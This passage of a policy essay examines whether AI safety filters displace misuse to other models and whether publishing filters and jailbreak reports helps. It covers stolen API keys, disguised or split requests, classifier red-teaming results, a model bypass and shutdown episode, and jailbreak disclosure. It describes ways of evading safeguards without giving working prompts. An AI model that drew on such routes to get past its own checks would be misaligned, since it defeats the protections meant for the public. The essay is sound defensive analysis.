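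None of these cases shows that disclosure caused anyone to move. The biology platform's developers could learn from the refusals themselves what to reroute, and Zhipu's employees had seen their attempts fail. Anthropic doesn't say whether they had read anything it published about its filters. There is good evidence that blocks displace some misuse, but no evidence yet that publishing a description of a filter displaces more.

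### Other reasons to use a substitute

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed the attackers' lower costs to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. (An API is the interface through which other programs use a model.) This is strong evidence that attackers use substitutes, but it doesn't show that they tried a protected model first, because they may have just wanted something cheap.

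Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) lists three barriers that had kept criminals from adopting AI: high costs, restricted access and little incentive to change tactics. All three were falling at once, so an increase in the use of open-weight models could have several causes. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, says state-backed groups moved to models on their own computers after companies banned the groups, but he gives no source.

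Many attackers use several models because each does a different job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the people behind a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing software they planned to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Neither example involves a user who left ChatGPT because it had blocked them.

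The same actors are sometimes caught misusing models from two companies. OpenAI confirmed that it had previously disrupted an actor whom Anthropic later reported, and Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda operation after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender. Either actor might have switched companies after a ban, but might equally have used both from the start.

Resold access, by contrast, often leads back to the same model. A request sent with a stolen Claude key still goes through Claude's classifiers, but the buyer avoids other safeguards, such as regional blocks, identity checks and account bans, and the key's owner gets the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such thefts have cost victims hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud charges. Pogorelec's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking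 tool that runs on stolen keys and that criminals sell on forums.

A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. He rotated them to mix his requests with those of the keys' owners, which makes it harder to find an attacker by looking for suspicious accounts. Some buyers of resold access don't get the model they paid for. One group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

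Human helpers are the least documented substitute. Someone whom an AI system refuses to help with an attack could hire a hacker instead, much as traffickers in Rotterdam turned to port employees, but the threat reports contain no clear example. Anthropic did find a network of fake dating apps on which Claude played most of the characters and paid workers made the video calls, but they did so because Claude couldn't, and no filter had blocked anything.

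| Where misuse may go | Closest type in criminology | Do attackers use it? | Did a filter drive them there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Place | Documented | Documented |
| An older or weaker version | Place | Documented | Documented |
| An open-weight model with safeguards removed | Place | Documented for open-weight models generally | Plausible |
| Resold or stolen access | Method | Documented | Plausible, but cost, bans and regional blocks are better explanations |
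| A disguised or divided request | Method | Documented | Documented |
| A human helper | Offender | Documented where a model lacked an ability | Plausible |

An attacker could also delay the misuse until an open-weight model catches up. That is plausible too, but there would be no record of the attacker waiting.

### How much the substitute can do

Displaced misuse does less harm when the substitute is weaker. In the total-harm formula, a block prevents 1 − sg of harm on average, where s is the share of blocked users who switch and g is the substitute's harm relative to the protected model's. The value of g depends on the task. The invented figures below assume that 80% of blocked users switch.

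| Task | Substitute's relative harm (g) | Harm prevented per block |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a phishing email | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Running a routine attack | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | 0.30 | 0.76 |

Stopping one AI system from writing phishing emails prevents little misuse because almost any other model can write them. Likewise, weaker models could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report on Fable 5.

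An independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, found a similar difference between tasks, according to Lawfare. Kimi was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It came out about two months after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2, so a filter on either model would have lost much of its value for the structured tasks within about two months. The delay was longer for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but the comparison doesn't show how much longer.

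A small gap in ability can make a big difference to a long project. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the protected model completes each step 90% of the time. The attack succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A substitute that completes each step 70% of the time succeeds in 3% of attacks, so its relative harm is about 0.08. If the substitute improves to 80% per step, its relative harm rises to 0.31, and at 85% it reaches 0.56. The value of a block can therefore fall quickly as the gap closes. The gap also matters less if attackers can check each step and repeat failed steps, as AI agents often can.

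The gap between open and frontier models may not last long, even for difficult attacks. The UK AI Security Institute expects that open models could soon have cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that small, cheap open-source models mean guardrails won't work in the long term.

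That is probably right about any particular ability, since a filter can't keep it scarce once people can download a model that has it. But if closed models keep gaining new abilities first, filtering the newest abilities can still delay their misuse. The value of that delay depends partly on how defenders use it. Anthropic gave some defenders early access to its Mythos models, and they used it to secure important software before attackers had anything similar.

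Distillation shortens this period. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities. It warns that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. If so, blocking distillation also protects the value of every other filter by keeping substitutes weaker for longer. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

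### Displacement by design

A fallback displaces blocked requests to a weaker model that the company has chosen and can monitor. Anthropic presented the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 as a better experience than a refusal. The switch could also keep some users from leaving for a model with fewer safeguards.

After a refusal, the average harm is sg, which comes from users who switch to an outside substitute. With a fallback, every flagged user goes to the weaker model, whose relative harm is f, counting the requests it refuses. If no one then switches to another model, the fallback is safer than a refusal when f is less than sg.

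Suppose half of refused users would switch to an outside substitute. If the substitute is 30% as harmful as the protected model, a fallback must be less than 15% as harmful as the protected model to improve on a refusal. If the substitute is 90% as harmful, the limit rises to 45%. Fallbacks therefore become easier to justify as open-weight models improve, and they are hardest to justify for requests where most people would give up after a refusal.

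Anthropic's launch tests don't show which case applies. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers prevented any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but it ran the tests in a mode that blocked responses instead of falling back to Opus 4.8. The result therefore measures only what an attacker can get from Fable 5, not from Opus 4.8.

### What happened when police closed drug markets

The best-measured online parallel is the closure of drug markets on the dark web. These markets are hidden websites where sellers post listings and buyers leave reviews, so researchers can follow trade from one site to another. In November 2014, police in Europe and the United States arrested 17 people and closed several markets, including Silk Road 2.0, which the FBI said had sales of at least $8 million a month. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, found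 that many dealers retired soon afterwards, but drug prices didn't rise and the crackdown's effects were limited in time and scope.

In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy and colleagues (2020) found the same resilience in a much larger set of closures. They used 133 million Bitcoin transactions to study 24 markets that had closed unexpectedly, some after police raids and others because of scams. Users quickly moved to surviving markets every time. Those who moved had been more active than those who didn't, so closures mainly drove away less active users.

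Police achieved more in 2017 by controlling the market that users moved to next. Dutch police secretly took over a market called Hansa before American authorities closed AlphaBay, a larger one. New registrations on Hansa rose about eightfold as AlphaBay's users moved there, and the Dutch police collected evidence on them until closing the site. In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) followed sellers who moved to another site, Dream Market. Sellers from Hansa were more likely to change their names or encryption keys, which meant losing the reputations they had built.

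A fallback is a little like Hansa because the company running it can watch the people it displaces, although Anthropic tells users about the switch. AI users should be able to switch at least as easily as drug dealers, since they have no reputation to lose and don't need other buyers and sellers to move with them. But a dealer who changes markets sells the same drug, while a blocked AI user may have to accept a worse model, so the drug markets are better evidence of how fast people move than of how much harm moves with them.

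### Honest users move too

Most of the people a filter displaces are probably honest. In the earlier example, the filter blocked 9,999 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. If users took half of each elsewhere, about 5,000 harmless requests would move, compared with 50 harmful ones.

Filters are especially likely to block security workers because their work resembles an attack. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. According to Bianco, who writes for the security company Cisco Talos, the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed their response. The filter, which was meant to protect against hackers, led Hugging Face to use a model made by Zhipu, a company that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

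Bianco calls such delays a safety penalty and says that attackers avoid it entirely. He exaggerates, since Claude refused most of the Iranian developer's direct requests and Zhipu had to abandon Fable 5. But he sensibly advises most organisations to track how often their models refuse and to have another model ready. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business, while most organisations would struggle to do so during an attack.

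Disclosing a list of blocked uses can help a security team set up an alternative before it needs one. The list may therefore increase displacement but make it less harmful. However, when honest users leave, the company loses information about the filter's mistakes. If the people it wrongly blocks most often stop using the model, complaints will fall even if the filter hasn't improved.

### How a study could measure displacement

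A study of AI filters could adapt the criminologists' comparison of a treated area, a buffer and a control area. It could treat the protected model as the treated area and the closest substitutes as the buffer, and measure cyber misuse on each. The substitutes would include the company's older models, its rivals' models, services that run popular open-weight models, and resellers. If the company introduced the filter to randomly chosen groups of customers in stages, those who hadn't yet received it could serve as the control group.

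Suppose monthly misuse falls from 200 cases to 80 on the protected model and rises from 100 to 160 on the substitute systems that form the buffer, while the control group stays level. The buffer's increase of 60 is half of the protected model's drop of 120, so half of that misuse has moved. If the buffer's operators detect only half of their cases, the true increase is 120 and all of the misuse has moved. Even then, harm may have fallen, because the substitutes may be weaker.

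This would measure the effect of the filter. To measure the effect of disclosure, the company would have to filter all users the same way and vary what it told them. Telling only some users wouldn't work well, because they could post the information for everyone else. The company could instead publish its rules for a random half of the topics and compare misuse in the two halves across all the systems. Decoy computers, like those in the booter study, could help because they record attacks whichever model the attacker used.

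Open-weight models will always be hard to include because people can run them privately. Download counts are a poor substitute. With the figures above, 99% of the displaced requests would be harmless, so researchers could learn almost nothing about misuse from a surge in downloads after a new filter.

Company logs alone can't show where blocked misuse goes. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid its monitoring. An inactive account looks the same whether its owner has given up or switched to DeepSeek. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. The filters may have driven attackers away, but Fable was available for only about two months of that period,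 and some misuse may have escaped detection.

Anthropic could see how the biology platform's rerouting worked because the developers happened to ask Claude to write much of the code. If they had written it themselves, Anthropic might have seen from the logs only that the refused requests had stopped.

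## Do published filters and reported flaws make other systems safer?

If blocked users can take their requests to another company's model, that company's filter matters as much as the one that blocked them. Openness could strengthen that filter if a company publishes a design that its competitors copy, or if a researcher reports a flaw that several companies then repair. Either would be the AI counterpart of diffusion of benefits, in which streets near a police patrol also become safer. Unlike those streets, though, an AI company has to act on the published design or reported flaw before its model becomes any safer.

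### A design that competitors can copy

Anthropic has published one filter design in detail, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a written constitution, whose rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. They then had a model they hadn't trained to refuse write examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers. They translated and reworded these examples and added known jailbreaks so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the same request in many forms.

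One classifier reads the user's message and another reads the answer. As the model writes, the second classifier keeps estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer partway through. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new training examples instead of collecting real ones.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break an early version of Anthropic's classifiers and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version also refused many harmless requests. The researchers then built a more practical one and tested it automatically. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time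 with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic adds that a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, turned up one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that some attacks exploited the gap between the two classifiers, so the researchers replaced both with one that reads the request and the answer together. A probe (a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity) saves computing by checking everything first and passing only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The new system adds only about 1% to the computing, and it flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic.

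Testers attacked each version to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The table shows how many attacks got more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Version | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
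| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

In about 1,736 hours, testers found no attack that got the last version to answer all eight questions. The improvement is less certain than it looks from the rates, because there were so few attacks. At the first version's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the third version. Bounty results may therefore be a poor guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do.

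Anthropic published the method behind its classifiers but not their weights. Sharma and colleagues printed full example rules, though they left out some details "to preserve system security". Competitors can copy the method, but attackers still have to send their attempts to Anthropic, which can ban them. If they had the weights, they could practise on their own computers without anyone noticing. However, outsiders can't check whether the filter on a commercial model matches the one in the paper.

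Companies read one another's publications. Cunningham and colleagues compare their design with OpenAI's two-tier filter, which OpenAI had described publicly, and build on academic work about probes. But nobody has shown that jailbreaks became rarer at another company because Anthropic published its method.

### A classifier that anyone can download

OpenAI disclosed more in October 2025, when it released two safety classifiers with their weights. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that anyone may download, change and use them. The classifiers read a policy written by the user, apply it to a piece of text, and give a decision with their reasoning, whereas most classifiers learn a fixed rule from thousands of examples. A gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating, then change its policy without retraining the classifier. OpenAI warns that the new classifiers are slow,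 and that one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

With this design, a company can use the public classifier with a secret policy and replace the policy if it leaks. This brings the design a little closer than most AI filters to Kerckhoffs's idea of a replaceable secret key. But an attacker could still look for text that confuses the classifier under almost any policy.

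*OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) reports arguments for and against releasing the classifiers. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said the release would make it easier to develop ways around them and similar safeguards. Attackers can use software to try huge numbers of prompts against a downloaded model, and some of the prompts that work will also fool models they can't download. OpenAI has reason to be cautious about this because the public classifiers are related to one it uses internally.

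Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term pain but stronger defences in the long run, because more people could study and improve the classifiers. Robert Trager of Oxford University argued that determined jailbreakers succeed anyway. His group had found by chance a method that beat every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. He therefore thought it was useful to give developers a tool that stops less determined people.

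Trager's argument depends on how many developers use the tool. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month on a large company's model, and publishing a classifier raises their success rate from 5% to 7%, which adds 20 successes. Suppose they also make 300 attempts a month on small services that have no filter, where every attempt works, and the free classifier would stop 60% of those. It would prevent 180 successes if every small service adopted it, so publication breaks even when the services that adopt it receive about 11% of the 300 attempts. If half of the blocked attackers moved to a small service without the classifier, the break-even point would double to about 22%.

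John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's tools, it may also adopt OpenAI's idea of safety. Letting each company write its own policy reduces this risk, but OpenAI's training still determines how the classifier applies that policy. Widespread use would also let one weakness affect many companies at once.

ROOST, which makes free online-safety tools, worked with OpenAI on the release. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* praises the release as a shared resource that nobody can ever withdraw. That permanence also means OpenAI can't recall a flawed version or make anyone install a better one.

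Zingg and colleagues compared open and closed models more generally and concluded that openness currently favours attackers. They cite some evidence that attacks succeed more often when attackers can study a model's guardrails, and stronger evidence that access to the model's weights helps them. Some of those attacks work on unrelated models, so one developer's openness can make another's product less safe. But they acknowledge that researchers learned much of what they know about weaknesses in closed models by studying open ones.

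Zingg and colleagues recommend judging weights, training data and development methods separately, because each helps attackers and defenders to a different degree. Anthropic's decision to publish a method without the weights fits that advice. They don't say how much risk each kind of openness adds, and they list measuring it as future work.

### A classifier that companies have to apply for

In November 2026, OpenAI offered other organisations a classifier for images of child sexual abuse without letting them download it. Older tools compare an image with a database of known abuse images, so they miss those that nobody has catalogued. The classifier estimates whether such an image shows abuse and whether AI may have generated it. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that the classifier is free to organisations that apply and are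 approved. They must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American centre that helped OpenAI train the classifier. ROOST offers a free program for both tasks.

OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flagged image would then be about twice as likely to show abuse, a difference that an organisation with only a few reviewers would notice.

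OpenAI (2026) published a model card describing the classifier's training, performance and limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier detected only 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether those classifiers have the same fault.

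Rodriguez and colleagues argue that hiding a gap like this doesn't remove it. A safety team that knows about it can set a lower threshold or send more images to human reviewers. Offenders can read the figure too, but they learn little from it about how to get a particular image past the classifier. Publishing error rates is therefore easier to justify than publishing weights. One of the article's writers, Camille François, is ROOST's founding president, so some of the article's praise comes from people close to the project.

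### What happened after Amazon found a bypass

Other companies can also learn from a reported flaw, but the best-known report of 2026, on the Amazon researchers' bypass of Claude Fable 5, mostly led to a dispute about how serious the flaw was. Amazon took the report to the US government on June 11, two days after the model's release. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

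At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the bypass was narrow. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

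Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration. By June 30, when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic had trained its new classifier to block the technique, although this increased false positives. Fable 5 returned the next day.

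Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders need AI to answer. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that a prompt fix or pause would have prevented the shutdown.

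If Anthropic's tests are right, the repair probably did little to reduce total harm, because anyone who wanted that exploit demonstration could still get it from weaker models, including downloadable ones. The new classifier only moved any danger to those models, or inconvenienced programmers if the demonstration was harmless. The repair would have achieved more if the same technique could also have unlocked something that only Fable 5 could do, but Anthropic says it found no sign of that.

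The episode may also make companies less willing to invite reports. A flaw report normally leads to repairs, but this one led to a product being taken off the market within about a day. A company that fears the same result has a reason to keep its testers quiet. But Anthropic responded by opening a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks and starting work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate them.

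### Rating a jailbreak

The resulting draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many different tasks and targets it works on
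- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a real attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. The Amazon bypass would apparently have received that rating. A company can raise the final rating if it thinks the scores understate the danger, but can't lower it.

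Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gives real help to experts, works on several kinds of target and takes a few tries. Finding it took her months of specialist work, and she tells only the company, so its discoverability score is zero. If somebody posts it online, the model and the technique stay the same, but the discoverability score rises to the maximum, which may move the jailbreak into a higher category.

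That is reasonable as a measure of danger, because more people can now use the jailbreak. It could also create a bad incentive. Anthropic promises to begin work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed them, so a researcher who thinks the company is too slow could publish the jailbreak to get a faster response.

The capability score may be too low when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. If each company counts its competitors' jailbroken models as tools that attackers already have, each can conclude that its own model adds nothing. All of them could then give a low rating to a jailbreak that is dangerous because it works everywhere.

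### Who gets to hear about a flaw

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that jailbreak reports reach too few of the companies that could use them. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a real channel for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

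OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties for jailbreaks that involve biological, chemical and similar weapons, but participants must sign secrecy agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even repaired flaws unless the company consents to disclosure. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither agreement seems to clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's new channel for cyber jailbreaks doesn't pay, but it requires no secrecy agreement, lets researchers tell other affected companies and allows them to publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

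A hypothetical example shows the harm a secrecy agreement can do. Suppose a jailbreak works on five companies' models, and attackers who found it on their own try it 100 times a month on each model. Repairing a model stops 90% of the attempts on it, and half of the blocked attackers switch to a model that still has the flaw, if there is one.

| Who learns of the flaw and repairs it | Successful attacks a month |
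|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 |
| One company | 455 |
| Three companies | 365 |
| All five companies | 50 |

The first repair prevents only 45 attacks because many attackers can switch to another model. Most of the benefit comes when the last companies repair their models and no easy substitute remains. In reality, attackers could still use an open-weight model, so repairs by every company would prevent fewer attacks than the last row shows.

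Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected companies. For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, rate them by a common standard and tell every affected company at the same time. It would then publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model and how long the repairs took. CERT/CC has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.

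Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Criminals can use a jailbreak that becomes public before the company fixes it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, and may be able to adapt its text afterwards. The case for secrecy also depends on the subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because the government put pressure on it over Fable 5. But stricter rules for biology could be justified whatever the government does, because a software vendor can patch a vulnerability that a jailbroken model reveals, and there is no equivalent way to protect people from a new biological weapon.

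These reasons don't explain why a company should stop a researcher from privately telling a competitor about a jailbreak, or from saying that one existed after it no longer works. Self-interest is a better explanation, because a successful jailbreak is embarrassing and a written record of it might help someone sue the company for negligence.

Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution. It says fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or to learn whether anyone had read their report. They also dispute that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term effort, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

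Google has a point about weaknesses in the model itself, which are hard to repair reliably. Its argument is less convincing for the classifiers around a model, because Anthropic trained and released a new classifier less than three weeks after the export controls. Even if a repair takes years, the company still needs to know what to repair.

Parts of a clearing house already exist. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC but can't make companies act on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much the members use this arrangement. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether it protects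 anyone.

### How much benefit has spread

The best evidence that one company's filter has helped another comes from the child-abuse classifier, which OpenAI let a few companies try before its release. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the images it flagged with high confidence were new abuse material, which a database of known images would have missed. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These are early results from companies working with OpenAI, and they aren't compared with results from the tools those companies used before.

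The benefit also came from access to a working tool rather than an explanation of how it works. The model card may help organisations use the classifier well, but fal could have found those images without it. This suggests a company can protect other companies' users while keeping its filter's weights private, at least when those companies are willing to send it their images.

The evidence for the downloadable classifiers is weaker. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes an event where engineers from several companies tested them for child-safety work, which shows interest but not a reduction in harm. ROOST expects reports of abuse to rise as more organisations get better tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same, so counting reports wouldn't show whether the classifiers reduce harm.

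Nobody has published a comparable measurement for jailbreaks. A clearing house could produce one by testing each reported jailbreak on every company's models, passing on the report, and repeating the test a month later. Some companies would have repaired the flaw anyway, so a before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the benefit of sharing reports. For minor jailbreaks, the clearing house could randomly choose which companies to tell first and compare them with those still waiting. It should also test reworded versions, because a repair that blocks only the reported text would pass the original test but give users little protection.

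## Can filters be disclosed to some people and not to others?

Companies already disclose parts of their filters to some people but not others. Government testers see the most, vetted customers work under looser limits, and the public gets reports with sensitive passages removed. A company could in principle get outside criticism this way without teaching attackers anything, but that depends on who sees the details and what they are free to say about them.

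### What government testers see

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI test filters by agreement with AI companies. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the work: informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems.

Anthropic gave both agencies early versions of its classifiers, along with models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger safeguards. They also received details of the filter's architecture, its known weaknesses and the content rules, including specific requests that it should block. Anthropic let them see the classifiers' scores too, so they could tell which failed attempts had come closer to succeeding, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only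 that an attempt failed.

With this help, the testers found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure the filter instead of just patching it.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, begun in May 2025, for the company's biology safeguards. UK AISI received unreleased versions of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI stopped banning the testers' accounts and switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack the remaining ones separately. The two teams met about once a week until August. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its rules or retraining its classifiers.

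According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account first. The public learns something about the filter's strength from this without learning how to beat it. But this is OpenAI's summary of UK AISI's opinion, and it doesn't include how long the search took before and after the repairs.

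Neither company says how many of these weaknesses its own staff would have found anyway. One hint comes from the launch of Claude Fable 5, when Anthropic reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, while UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Greater skill, better tools or inside knowledge could explain the difference.

The public can check very little of this. In May 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST refers readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts for what changed as a result of CAISI's work with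 them.

UK AISI publishes more, including assessments of named models. Its report on trends across two years of testing gives aggregated results, which show that protection varies substantially between developers, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Customers and attackers would both want to know which developers have the weakest protection.

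### Looser limits for vetted users

Trusted access gives vetted users a model with part of its filter removed, without telling them how the filter works. In June 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards to a group of security teams and infrastructure companies. It planned a separate programme for biologists, who would get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones.

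Vetting some users can make a strict public filter more tolerable. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 harmless requests each month, and 6,000 of them come from security companies. Vetting those companies and letting their harmless requests through would remove 60% of the mistaken blocks without loosening the filter for anyone else.

An impostor who passes the identity check no longer faces a filter in that area. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it might catch him afterwards. Outsiders know that the programme exists and roughly who qualifies, but they can't check whom the company turned down or how often vetted users have abused their access.

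Vetted defenders also get a fairly short head start. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Results with and without the filter

Someone reading a redacted report can't tell whether a missing passage was dangerous or merely embarrassing. One remedy is for an outsider to read the full version and vouch for the public one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which published findings on an OpenAI model after OpenAI had reviewed them for confidential material. METR stated that the review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone. That reassurance depends on METR's independence, but it is much better than the company's word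 alone.

Another remedy is to publish a different kind of information. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, proposes that companies report how a model performs on dangerous tasks before and after they add safeguards. The second test would include deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards. The invented figures below show why all of these results matter. They give the percentage of attack tasks that each company's model completes.

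| Company | Filter off | Filter on, plain requests | Filter on, skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| B | 90% | 4% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 4% | 70% |

If the companies published only the middle column, all three would look equally safe. Company A's filter does almost nothing, but its model isn't capable of much harm. Company B has a dangerous model and a good filter. Company C's filter works only on people who don't try to bypass it.

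FAR.AI tried a rough version of this on four models that are now obsolete. It couldn't test the models with their safeguards removed, so it used a harmless chemistry quiz to estimate their knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers needed both tests to identify the problem with GPT-4o.

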